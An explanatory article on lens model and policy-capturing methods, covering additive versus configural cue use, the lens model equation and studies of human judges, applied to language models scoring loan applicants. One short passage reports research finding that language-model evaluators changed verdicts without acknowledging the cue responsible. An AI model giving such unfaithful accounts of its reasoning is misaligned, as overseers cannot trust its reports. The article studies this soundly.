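# Do Language Models Weigh Cues Separately or in Combination? Measuring Their Judgments with Lens Model Methods

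## Cues, weights and interactions in judgment

A loan officer and a diagnosing doctor each turn several facts about a case into one judgment. Psychologists call the facts cues and whoever makes the judgment the judge. Since the 1950s, they have collected many judgments from the same judge and used statistics to estimate how much each cue counted. Researchers have now begun to apply these methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The main question is still whether each cue adds its own amount to the judgment regardless of the other cues, or whether its effect depends on them.

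### Three rules for one loan score

Suppose a bank has a language model score loan applicants from 0 to 100. Each application states three cues: yearly income, existing debt and years in the current job. The model's judgment policy is the rule relating scores to cues that an observer would infer from many applications. Quite different policies could produce the scores. In the invented examples below, S is the score, I is income and D is debt (both in thousands of dollars), and T is years in the current job.

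The simplest candidate is a weighted sum:

$$S = 40 + 0.5I - D + 2T$$

Every extra thousand dollars of debt lowers the score by one point, whatever the person's income. Statisticians call such a rule additive, because the effect of each cue doesn't depend on the values of the others. It is also linear, because each extra unit of a cue changes the score by the same amount.

Perhaps debt weighs more heavily as it mounts:

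$$S = 32.5 + 0.5I - 0.025D^2 + 2T$$

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars of debt now subtracts 7.5 points, and the next 10,000 dollars subtract 12.5. This is curvature, which means that the effect of a single cue does not follow a straight line. The policy is no longer linear, but it is still additive, because a given debt subtracts the same number of points at every income.

Or debt might matter only when income is low, say below 50,000 dollars:

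$$S = 40 + 0.5I + 2T - 2D \quad \text{if } I < 50$$

$$S = 40 + 0.5I + 2T \quad \text{if } I \geq 50$$

Here nobody can say what a debt of 30,000 dollars costs an applicant without knowing the applicant's income. For applicants with four years in their jobs, the three policies give these scores:

| Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Weighted sum | Sum with curvature | Configural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
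| 30 | 10 | 53 | 53 | 43 |
| 30 | 20 | 43 | 45.5 | 23 |
| 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 3 |
| 80 | 10 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| 80 | 20 | 68 | 70.5 | 88 |
| 80 | 30 | 58 | 58 | 88 |

The weighted sum and the curved rule give the same result at debts of 10,000 and 30,000 dollars, so an observer who tried only those two amounts could not tell the rules apart.

The configural rule also differs from both additive policies because the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as a difference between differences, which is zero when the cues don't interact. Under either additive policy, raising debt from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars lowers the score by 20 points at both incomes, so the difference between the two drops is zero. Under the configural rule, the same increase lowers the low earner's score by 40 points and leaves the high earner's unchanged, so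 the difference is 40.

Regressions usually allow for an interaction by adding the product of two cues. This formula reproduces the last column of the table exactly:

$$S = 40 + 0.5I + 2T - 3.2D + 0.04ID$$

The product formula and the if-then rule are still different policies, however. For someone who earns 55,000 dollars, the product formula deducts one point per thousand dollars of debt, while the if-then rule deducts nothing. So an interaction shows that the effect of debt varies with income, but researchers need scores at more than two incomes to find out how it varies.

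A judge uses cues configurally when the meaning or weight of one cue depends on the others, and this appears statistically as interactions. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, describes two common forms. A disjunctive rule gives most weight to the high cues, and a conjunctive rule gives most weight to the low ones. In Ganzach's example, two mental patients have the same average score on two equally important tests of how ill they are, but one has two moderate scores and the other has one high and one low. A linear judge rates them about equally ill. A disjunctive judge rates the patient with uneven scores as more ill, and a conjunctive judge rates that patient as less ill.

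Curvature can also produce this pattern, as Ganzach discusses. If a judge squares each test score and adds the squares, two scores of 5 give 50, while a 9 and a 1 give 82. The patient with uneven scores is again judged worse, although the rule is additive. Ganzach preferred the configural reading of such data because it is more parsimonious. A more direct check is to vary each cue separately and compute the difference between differences, which is zero if curvature is the only cause.

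### The lens model and policy capturing

Whether the loan scores are any good depends on the criterion, the true state or outcome that a judgment is about, which here is whether the applicant repays. A lens model diagram has the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues and come together again at the judgment, much as a convex lens gathers light. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues give the usual terms in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. A cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the criterion, and its utilization is the strength of its relation to the judgment. An arc between the criterion and the judgment represents accuracy, typically measured as the correlation between the two. Other lines link the cues to each other, because cues tend to go together in real cases, as income and job tenure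 might.

How well a cue predicts the outcome can differ from how much it affects the judgment. Job tenure might predict repayment well but barely affect the score, or affect the score strongly without predicting repayment at all. The lens model equation, a formula from the 1960s, divides accuracy into parts that reflect such mismatches.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study perception. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, treats problems like size constancy, the ability to judge an object's size correctly even though its image on the retina shrinks with distance. People have only fallible cues for such judgments. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how Brunswik studied this in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter followed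 a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 situations in which the cues occurred together as they do in ordinary life. The picture of the lens goes back to a colleague, Fritz Heider. Kaufmann and colleagues think researchers often overlook his part in it.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. His work drew on two studies by his students, which Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had also taken an IQ test, which served as the criterion. One regression related the IQ scores to four Rorschach cues, and a separate regression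 for each clinician related their estimates to the same four cues. Comparing the two sets of weights showed where a clinician relied on cues that predicted IQ poorly or neglected cues that predicted it well.

In the other study, clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients responded to surgical anesthesia. The study had no objective outcome to compare these judgments with, so Hammond omitted the left side of the lens and compared the regressions of two judges with each other. In this one-sided approach, which psychologists later called policy capturing, researchers regress a judge's judgments of many cases on the cues and treat the result as a description of the judge's policy. It became the most widely used version of the lens model, partly because a criterion is often missing, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

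Paul Hoffman set out the statistics for individual judges a few years later. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wrote a judgment J as a weighted sum of k cues,

$$J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

and chose the weights so that the sum would correlate as highly as possible with what the judge had actually said. Two of the four judges in the paper rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues each; the other two rated the sociability of 150 people from eight personality scores. All four came back several days later and judged the same profiles again, which let Hoffman see how far they agreed with themselves. For judges whose reading of one item "may be contingent upon a second", Hoffman proposed a model built from products of cues, like the product of income and debt above. Hoffman also counted curved effects as "configurational". Ganzach's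 narrower sense, in which the weight of one cue must depend on other cues, is the one to keep here, because a curved effect can still stand on its own.

The word "paramorphic" in Hoffman's title is a caution that a regression may predict every judgment and still not be the process that produced it. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other.

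Dhami and Mumpower illustrate policy capturing with a later study of bail decisions, in which Dhami and Ayton mailed 41 invented cases to 81 British court judges. The cases varied on nine cues, including the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were duplicates, used to measure how consistently a judge gives the same judgment when the same cues appear again. The researchers left another seven out of the fitting so that they could test each fitted policy on them. A policy captured by regression consists of the cues that made a detectable difference, the weight and direction of each, the shape of its effect, the rule for combining them, and the share of the variation in judgments that these together account for.

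The terms "policy" and "criterion" can mislead readers from computer science. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, lists them among the "false friends" between the fields. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and in some programming libraries, a criterion is the error measure that training minimizes. Machine-learning researchers would describe what psychologists call policy capturing as fitting a behavioral surrogate model.

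### A language model as the judge

Policy capturing treats a language model as a judge that receives cues and returns a judgment, both as text. The prompt might contain an applicant's income, debt and job tenure, with an instruction to give a number from 0 to 100. As Laubrock explains for readers from psychology, the model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an internal state for every token in each of several dozen layers. Each state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the state at the last position.

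The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software may take the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same application can score 62 on one run and 67 on the next. Human judges are inconsistent too, but a researcher can submit one application to a model a hundred times in separate conversations, and the model won't remember its earlier answers. If the developer discloses the probabilities, they give a finer measure than the answer alone. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026), for instance, recorded both the models' choices between options A and B and the logarithms of the probabilities.

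Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. The final answer can then draw on this reasoning as well as the prompt, so a model may follow one policy with the reasoning step and another without it. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* ran four of its twelve models both ways. The written reasoning may not show which policy a model followed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models acting as evaluators often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the cue that caused the change.

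Policy capturing infers the weight of each cue from the judgments themselves. In the experimental version described in *What Counts as Evidence* (2026), researchers change one cue, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the final judgment changes. The paper distinguishes this effect from the model's ability to identify the cue when asked. A model may correctly report that an applicant owes 30,000 dollars and still give the same score it would have given without the debt.

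### Why the form of the policy matters

A short list describes an additive policy. It has one weight per cue if the effects are linear, or one graph per cue if they are curved. An auditor at the bank could review the list and object to any item. In *Whose Alignment*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated such lists from yes-or-no decisions to compare language models with an organization's past decisions, including real consumer credit decisions. They were concerned that a model can reach the right decision while weighting the information differently from the organization using it.

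If the policy is configural, the same list can be accurate on average and wrong about individual applicants. Take the last column of the table, and suppose that half the applicants earn 30,000 dollars and half earn 80,000. Each extra thousand dollars of debt subtracts one point on average, the same as under the weighted sum, but it subtracts two points for the low earners and none for the high earners. The average also changes with the mix of applicants, even if the bank's policy stays the same. It would be 1.8 points if nine in ten were low earners and 0.2 if one in ten were. Kaufmann and colleagues add in a note that when a process is not additive, it may be impossible to say how important any single cue is.

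A cue's average effect is most misleading when another cue reverses its meaning. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, found such a case in a stockbroker's ratings of invented companies. The broker took a high dividend as a good sign when a company's profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. When asked why, he explained that a dividend makes up for poor prospects, whereas a company with good prospects should invest the money in growth. Averaging over both kinds of company partly cancels these opposite effects, so a cue that the broker used with some care can look unimportant.

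Many cases would not reveal such differences. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, compares rules that a medical school might apply to test scores, grades and interview ratings. Under one rule, the school rejects anyone with a serious weakness. Under another, it selects applicants for their strengths. Applicants who are good at everything, or bad at everything, fare much the same under either rule. But an applicant with one very low mark and otherwise excellent marks would be rejected under the first rule and accepted under the second.

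## The lens model equation

Suppose the bank knows what share of each loan the applicant paid back. Lens model researchers call the correlation between the language model's scores and these shares achievement, written $r_a$. A moderate $r_a$ could mean that the model weights the cues badly, that it weights them well but adds random variation, or that repayment depends mostly on events not recorded on the application form. The lens model equation splits $r_a$ into parts that correspond to these explanations, plus one for anything that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out. Configural cue use can appear in that last part, but often doesn't.

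Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the first version of the lens model equation in 1964, in a paper on how people predict an outcome from several cues. The version used today comes from Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in psychological measurement. The journal's editor had asked him to review their manuscript, and his review included a simpler equation, meant only to help them. Hammond urged the editor to publish it. Tucker was astonished, but he rewrote the review as a three-page paper, *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964). Thomas Stewart tells this story in an obituary of Tucker in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* (2004).

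### Deriving the equation

The derivation starts with two regressions on the same cases and the same cues, one for the criterion $Y_e$ (e for environment) and one for the judgments $Y_s$ (s for subject, the judge). Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them in this form, apart from the constants:

$$Y_e = \beta_{e,0} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j}X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

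$$Y_s = \beta_{s,0} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j}X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

Each regression splits its variable into a predicted part, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a residual $\varepsilon$. With hats for the predicted parts, $Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e$ and $Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$. All five quantities in the equation are correlations among these pieces:

| Symbol | Name | Correlation between |
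|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | achievement | the criterion and the judgments |
| $R_e$ | environmental predictability | the criterion and its predicted values |
| $R_s$ | the judge's linear fit | the judgments and their predicted values |
| $G$ | matching | the two sets of predicted values |
| $C$ | residual correlation | the two sets of residuals |

The covariance of the criterion with the judgments is the sum of four covariances, one for each pairing of a piece of $Y_e$ with a piece of $Y_s$:

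$$\text{Cov}(Y_e, Y_s) = \text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_e, \hat{Y}_s) + \text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_e, \varepsilon_s) + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon_e, \hat{Y}_s) + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon_e, \varepsilon_s)$$

The two middle terms are zero. The residuals from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every cue in that regression, so they are also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of those cues, including the predicted values from the other regression. This argument fails if the two regressions use different cues. Stewart (1976) extended the equation to that case in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*.

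Dividing by the standard deviations of $Y_e$ and $Y_s$ turns the covariance on the left into $r_a$. On the right, the predicted values of the criterion have a standard deviation $R_e$ times that of the criterion itself, and the residuals have one $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ times as large. The same holds for the judge with $R_s$. The result is Tucker's equation:

$$r_a = \underbrace{G R_e R_s}_{\text{linear term}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}_{\text{residual term}}$$

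The derivation doesn't assume that the judge adds up cues. The equation is an identity that holds for any judge on any set of cases, so the fact that it holds is no evidence about how the judge works. Because $r_a$ is a correlation, it also doesn't reflect errors in the overall level of the scores. A model that scores every applicant 20 points too high has the same $r_a$ as it would without the extra 20 points.

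### A worked example

Let the cues predict repayment with $R_e = 0.80$ and the model's scores with $R_s = 0.90$. The two weighted sums agree closely, with $G = 0.95$, and the residuals have a slight correlation, $C = 0.10$. Then

$$r_a = (0.95)(0.80)(0.90) + (0.10)(0.60)(0.436) = 0.684 + 0.026 = 0.710$$

The linear term accounts for 96 percent of the achievement. The residual term is small partly because $C$ is small and partly because $C$ is multiplied by the two square roots, whose product here is 0.26. Even a perfect residual correlation would add only 0.26 to the achievement.

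The equation also shows what would help. Perfect matching, with everything else unchanged, would raise $r_a$ only from 0.71 to 0.75. Replacing the model's scores with the predictions of its own regression would do slightly better. Then $R_s$ is 1, the residual term disappears, and achievement is $G R_e$, or 0.76. The substitution removes random variation from the scores, but it also removes whatever valid information the residuals held. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, derived the condition under which the substitution pays:

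$$G R_e (1 - R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

In the example the left side is 0.076 and the right side 0.026, so the regression beats the judge it came from by 0.05.

$R_e$ is an upper limit on the accuracy of any weighted sum of these cues. A judge who uses valid information of another kind can exceed it. If $C$ were 1 in the example, $r_a$ would be 0.95, well above the $R_e$ of 0.80. Dhami and Mumpower describe $R_e$ as an upper limit on achievement, which holds for a judge whose residual term is zero or negative.

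Hammond, Hursch and Todd first applied the equation in 1964, to another researcher's data. In the original study, clinicians with three levels of training had predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues, and the study had concluded that experience did not improve performance. As Dhami and Mumpower recount, the reanalysis found that the three groups had similar values of $R_s$ and $C$ but different values of $G$. Clinicians with more training weighted the cues more closely to the weights that best predicted IQ, a difference that was not visible when only overall accuracy was compared.

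### What the residual correlation can reveal

$C$ is positive when the judge and the criterion depart from their weighted sums in the same direction on the same cases. This can happen because the judge uses a valid curve or interaction, or a valid cue that the researcher left out of the regressions.

Goldberg's data include a case where the residual term mattered. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test, the MMPI, to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians believed that patterns among these scores distinguished the two groups, so the task is a natural place to look for configural judgment. Over all the patients, the typical clinician had $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The linear term contributes 0.24 and the residual term 0.05, for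 an achievement of just under 0.3. But in one sample of 181 patients, $G$ was only 0.24 and $C$ was 0.19, and each term contributed about 0.10. About half of the clinicians' accuracy in that sample came from something outside the weighted sum, and regression models of their judgments were less accurate than the clinicians themselves (0.13 against 0.20).

Since the clinicians worked from the same 11 scores as the regressions, curvature or configural use is a plausible source of $C$. In field data, an omitted cue is often more likely. Karelaia and Hogarth found larger values of $C$ in studies where judges had to work out the cues for themselves, and inferred that these judges were relying on information missing from the researchers' models. The same would apply to a language model that reads whole loan files while the researcher codes only income, debt and job tenure. If the language model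 uses a sign of reliability in the applicant's covering letter, $C$ will be positive even if it simply adds that sign to the other cues.

A researcher can test a suspected source of the residual correlation by adding it to both regressions. If the product of income and debt accounts for the correlation, adding it will move that part of the achievement from the second term to the first, while $r_a$ stays the same. So how $r_a$ divides between the two terms depends on which predictors the researcher includes.

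A $C$ near zero is much harder to interpret. For example, applicants might fall into four equally common groups, with low or high income and low or high debt. A configural model gives 20 points to applicants with low income and high debt and 60 to everyone else. The best-fitting weighted sum gives 30 to applicants with low income and high debt, 70 to those with high income and low debt, and 50 to the other two groups. The sum is off by 10 points for every applicant, and $R_s$ is 0.82.

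The value of $C$ depends on how repayment works. The table below shows three possibilities for this model. The last row shows a second model, whose scores are the weighted sum plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. In every row, chance events affect repayment just enough to hold $R_e$ at 0.71.

| Judge | Effect of debt on repayment | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | $r_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
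| Configural | Same at both incomes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Configural | Only at low income | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Configural | Only at high income | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| Additive, with random variation | Same at both incomes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The judge gives identical scores in the first three rows, yet $C$ ranges from −0.71 to 0.71. An interaction in the scores doesn't affect $C$ when repayment has no corresponding interaction. The first and last rows therefore agree on every number in the equation, although one judge is configural and the other additive. $G$ doesn't distinguish the two judges either, because it compares only the linear parts. These match perfectly in every row, so $G$ is 1.00 throughout, even where the judge has the interaction backwards.

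Random variation also lowers $C$ when the judge's configural use is valid. If the configural judge in the second row varied at random by the same 10 points as the additive one, $C$ would drop from 0.71 to 0.50 with no change in how that judge combines income and debt. The $C$ in the worked example could also easily be due to sampling error, since the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.10 with 100 cases. The one negative average $C$ among Goldberg's seven samples, −0.16, came from the smallest, with 42 patients.

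### Linear fit and consistency

$R_s$ has the most misleading name of the five. Karelaia and Hogarth call it response consistency. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines it as the reliability with which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and then, "in other words", as the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. These are different quantities. The configural model in the table would give each applicant the same score on a second run as on the first, so it is perfectly consistent, but its $R_s$ is 0.82.

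As Dhami and Mumpower explain, Hammond and his colleagues distinguished in 1975 between "cognitive control", the similarity between a person's judgments and the predictions of the best-fitting model, and "consistency", the agreement between repeated judgments. Inconsistency lowers $R_s$ because no regression on the cues can predict random variation. Curvature, configural use and omitted cues also lower it, as does a change of policy partway through the cases, because the regression estimates a single set of weights. In *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) object to the equation because $R_s$ and $C$ may reflect a shift in how a judge uses the cues but can't show when it happened.

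Separating these causes requires repeated cases, which *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* included. Nurses assessed patients' risk from vital signs and symptoms, both in written cases and with physically simulated patients, and were less accurate with the simulated ones. In a version of the equation for yes-or-no judgments, this loss came from lower $G$, meaning that the nurses' policies fitted the simulated patients less well. They applied their policies equally steadily in both settings, with no difference in cognitive control or in the consistency of their repeated judgments.

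A high $R_s$ can also be misleading. Regression fits some of the noise in any sample, and more when there are many cues and few cases. With 11 cues and 42 cases, random judgments would typically produce an $R_s$ of about 0.5. Checking the fitted weights on new cases removes this inflation.

### When there is no criterion

Achievement ($r_a$), $R_e$, $G$ and $C$ can't be computed without criterion values, which leaves only $R_s$ and the captured weights. Some researchers have used experts' judgments in place of the criterion, but $r_a$ then measures agreement with the experts, who may be wrong.

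The algebra works for any two variables regressed on the same cues, so a second judge's judgments can replace the criterion. $G$ then measures how closely the linear parts of the two judges' policies agree, and a positive $C$ means the two judges depart from their weighted sums in similar ways.

With a language model, the second judge can be the same model run again on the same cases. This distinguishes the two models that are tied in the table. The configural model's two runs correlate perfectly, with the linear term accounting for 0.67 of the correlation and the residual term for the other 0.33, and $C$ is 1. The additive model's two runs correlate at 0.67, all of it from the linear term, and $C$ is zero apart from sampling error. Random variation differs from run to run, so only systematic departures from the weighted sum can make the two sets of residuals agree. The test detects these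 departures even when they are unrelated to repayment, whereas the ordinary $C$ does not. It doesn't identify the kind of departure, because curvature would produce the same result, as would an uncoded feature of the prompt, such as an applicant's name, that pushed the score the same way both times. The same reasoning applies to the gap between $R_s$ and the noise ceiling, which is the most that any model of the cues could explain given the judge's inconsistency.

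### Matching and the similarity of weights

It is tempting to read $G$ as the similarity of two lists of weights. But $G$ correlates predicted values, and those depend on the cues as well as the weights. Matrix notation, which Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, applied to the lens model, makes the difference visible. If $\beta_e$ and $\beta_s$ are the two lists of weights and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the cues, then

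$$G = \frac{\beta_e^\top \Sigma\, \beta_s}{\sqrt{\beta_e^\top \Sigma\, \beta_e}\,\sqrt{\beta_s^\top \Sigma\, \beta_s}}$$

Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives the cosine of the two lists of weights, a common measure of similarity that is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The two measures agree if the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Otherwise the cosine can be much higher or much lower.

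Suppose that repayment depends only on savings, that a model bases its judgments only on income, and that the two cues correlate at 0.9 among the bank's applicants. The cosine is 0 because the two lists have no cue in common. $G$ is 0.9 because people with high incomes mostly have high savings. Karelaia and Hogarth point out, and Dhami and Mumpower repeat, that judges can reach a high $G$ with the wrong weights when the cues are strongly correlated.

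Suppose instead that income and debt correlate at 0.9, since people who earn more borrow more. With both cues in standard units, the weights on income and debt are 1 and −0.5 for repayment, and 1 and −1 for the model. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.95, but $G$ is only 0.57. Income and debt nearly cancel in the model's linear score, so the score depends on the small differences between each person's income and debt, while repayment still depends noticeably on income itself.

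Researchers sometimes correlate the two lists of weights instead of taking the cosine. Correlation is a third measure, because it first subtracts each list's average. Weights of 5, 5 and 6 have a cosine of 0.99 with weights of 6, 5 and 5, but a correlation of −0.5. When all the weights are similar in size, the correlation reflects only their small differences.

Which measure to use depends on the question. $G$ shows how far two linear policies would agree on a particular set of applicants. It can change when the applicants change, even if both policies stay fixed. For example, if income and savings were unrelated, the $G$ of 0.9 would fall to 0. The cosine shows whether the two policies give the cues similar relative weight. Researchers have used it to compare language models with past court and credit decisions. Its value depends on the cues' units, so switching income from dollars to thousands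 of dollars changes it unless the researcher standardizes the cues. It is also unreliable when the cues are strongly correlated, because a regression then can't estimate each cue's weight precisely.

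## What studies of human judges found

Experts often say that they read patterns instead of adding up separate facts. Slovic noted that many financial analysts claim nobody can interpret a recent change in a stock's price without knowing how many shares were traded. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected the personality profiles in Goldberg's data, chose them in the 1950s because clinicians believed that such profiles also had to be read as patterns. If these experts are right about themselves, interactions between cues should account for much of the variation in their judgments, and a weighted sum of the cues should predict those judgments poorly.

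### Radiologists and stockbrokers

In 1968 Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer tested the claim directly with radiologists, who judged from signs on X-rays whether gastric ulcers were malignant. They used analysis of variance, which suits factorial designs, where every value of each cue is combined with every value of the others. It divides the variation in a judge's ratings into main effects, each due to one cue alone, and interactions between cues. According to Slovic, the radiologists used the signs configurally in many instances, but this only slightly influenced their diagnoses overall, and a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation. Brown and Solomon (1989), in *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, put the share of variation due to all the interactions together at about 10 percent, which was high for psychological research at the time.

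Slovic then tried the technique on two young stockbrokers. Broker A chose 11 facts that he would need before recommending a stock, such as its near-term prospects and its ratio of price to earnings. Slovic gave each fact two values, such as good and poor. All the combinations would have made 2,048 companies, so he used 128 of them. That is enough to estimate the main effects and the two-way interactions if more complicated interactions are negligible. The brokers took the descriptions of the companies home in a notebook and rated them over three weeks on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending buying.

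The brokers looked much like the radiologists when effects were measured by variance. Main effects accounted for 72 percent of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 80 percent in Broker B's, while significant interactions accounted for 7 and 5 percent. But Slovic suspected that these percentages understated the importance of the interactions, because variance depends on the square of an effect. Good near-term prospects raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points, while his largest interaction had a magnitude of 0.48. The first effect is about 4.5 times as large as the second but accounts for about 20 times as much variance. When Slovic added up the magnitudes of the effects, interactions made up 27 percent of the total for Broker A and 19 percent for Broker B.

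These higher figures may be too high, because Slovic counted only effects that passed a significance test, and effects that pass by chance tend to look larger than they are. The 11 facts form 55 pairs, so about three pairs would pass at the 5 percent level by chance even if a broker simply added up the facts. Each broker had five significant pairs. The evidence is more persuasive for two of these pairs, which were significant for both brokers and had almost the same form, even though the brokers otherwise agreed rather little (their ratings correlated at 0.32). Both pairs involved the trend in trading volume and a trend in the stock's price. Broker A had a sensible explanation for one of them. If a price falls while few shares change hands, the owners must have enough confidence to hold on, but if it falls on heavy trading, everyone is selling.

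### Auditors

Early research on auditors found even less evidence of configural cue use. In 1974 Ashton asked auditors to evaluate internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. All the interactions together accounted for an average of 6.4 percent of the variance in an auditor's judgments. Brown and Solomon suspected that this task gave auditors no good reason to use the cues configurally, so they looked for a task that would.

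Brown and Solomon studied judgments about accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. To check that these debts exist, an auditor can ask the customers to confirm them, or can verify the sales and watch for the payments. Because each procedure can partly replace the other, good results from one leave the other with little to add. An auditor should therefore lower the estimated risk of an error a good deal after good results from one procedure, and only slightly more after good results from the other. This is an interaction, and Brown and Solomon could predict its form before they collected any ratings.

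Ninety-five auditors with three or four years' experience each read 16 checklists and rated the risk from 0 to 100. Each checklist showed whether staff had completed each of five audit procedures. For 79 of the auditors (83 percent), at least one interaction accounted for more than 4 percent of the variance in their ratings. The interactions above this threshold accounted for an average of 16 percent of the variance for these auditors. The predicted interaction passed the threshold for 46 auditors and accounted for an average of 12.7 percent of the variance in their ratings, twice what Ashton had found for all interactions combined.

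The 83 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixteen ratings are just enough to estimate an average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions, leaving none to measure random variation, so Brown and Solomon used a pilot study to help set their threshold. If random variation made up 15 percent of the variance in each auditor's ratings, more than a third of perfectly additive auditors would still have at least one interaction above 4 percent. Chance is a much poorer explanation of the predicted interaction, which passed the threshold almost twice as often as the next most common one and had the predicted form in 45 of the 46 cases.

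Brown and Solomon also removed the predicted interaction from the regressions of those 45 auditors to measure how much it mattered. The predicted risk ratings changed by an average of 8.8 points, with the largest changes for nine auditors. When both procedures were complete, the full regressions predicted a risk rating of about 18 for these nine, while the regressions without the interaction predicted 2.5. Someone who planned an audit from the simpler regressions would badly underestimate the risk these auditors still saw. Schepanski had obtained a similar result in 1983 with judgments of creditworthiness. Analysis of variance favored a linear model, but leaving out the configural terms made the predictions substantially worse.

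Whether an auditor used cues configurally seems to have depended on the task. Of the 95 auditors in the receivables experiment, 46 had first evaluated internal controls, as in Ashton's study, and Brown and Solomon selected them because they were classed as not configural on that task. The other 49 started with the receivables task. Seventy-nine auditors showed an interaction on receivables, so at least 30 of them came from the group classed as not configural on internal controls. Some of those 30 may have shown an interaction only by chance, for the reason just given. The receivables task could also have encouraged careful reasoning about the procedures, because auditors first answered questions about the purpose of each one and a computer alerted them to apparent inconsistencies in their ratings.

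### Admissions, votes and choices

Most researchers had no predicted interaction to look for. They fitted a linear regression to whatever judgments they could get, and it usually did well. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reviewed such work on judges including graduate admissions committees, loan officers, military officers, literary critics and trout hatchery employees. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variance in their judgments. Researchers had also modeled the roll-call votes of US senators.

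The same review contains evidence that people did not always add up the information they received. Norman Anderson and his colleagues found that people typically averaged it, in a wide range of tasks. Learning a favorable fact can lower an average even though it raises the sum. For example, if someone has two facts worth 9 points each and learns a third worth 6, the sum rises from 18 to 24, but the average falls from 9 to 8. When people average, the effect of a fact therefore depends on which other facts are present. If every case has the same list of cues and their weights stay fixed, an average and a weighted sum produce the same pattern of judgments, so most policy-capturing studies could not have distinguished between the two.

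People showed clearer signs of configural use when they chose between several options. Those who thought aloud as they chose tended to start by rejecting any option that fell short on some attribute, and they weighed advantages against disadvantages only among the options that remained. The first step is configural because a serious flaw rules out an option however good its other attributes are. Slovic and colleagues noted that people seemed to take more of these shortcuts when they had many options or little time. People who rate one case at a time, as in most lens model studies, may need them less.

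### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

If a regression captures most of a judge's policy, an organization could replace the judge with the regression. Goldberg had worked out when this would improve accuracy. To see how often it does, he fitted a linear regression to each of the 29 clinicians' ratings, then compared the clinician's ratings and the regression's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

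The typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical regression's predictions correlated at 0.31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the regression was more accurate than the clinician. The regressions were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, so their advantage was not due to being tested on the same patients used to fit them.

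The regressions did better because they removed random variation from the clinicians' ratings. Goldberg wrote that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction changes the rating given to the same profile. These effects mostly cancel out in a regression on hundreds of ratings, and the resulting formula applies the same weights to every patient.

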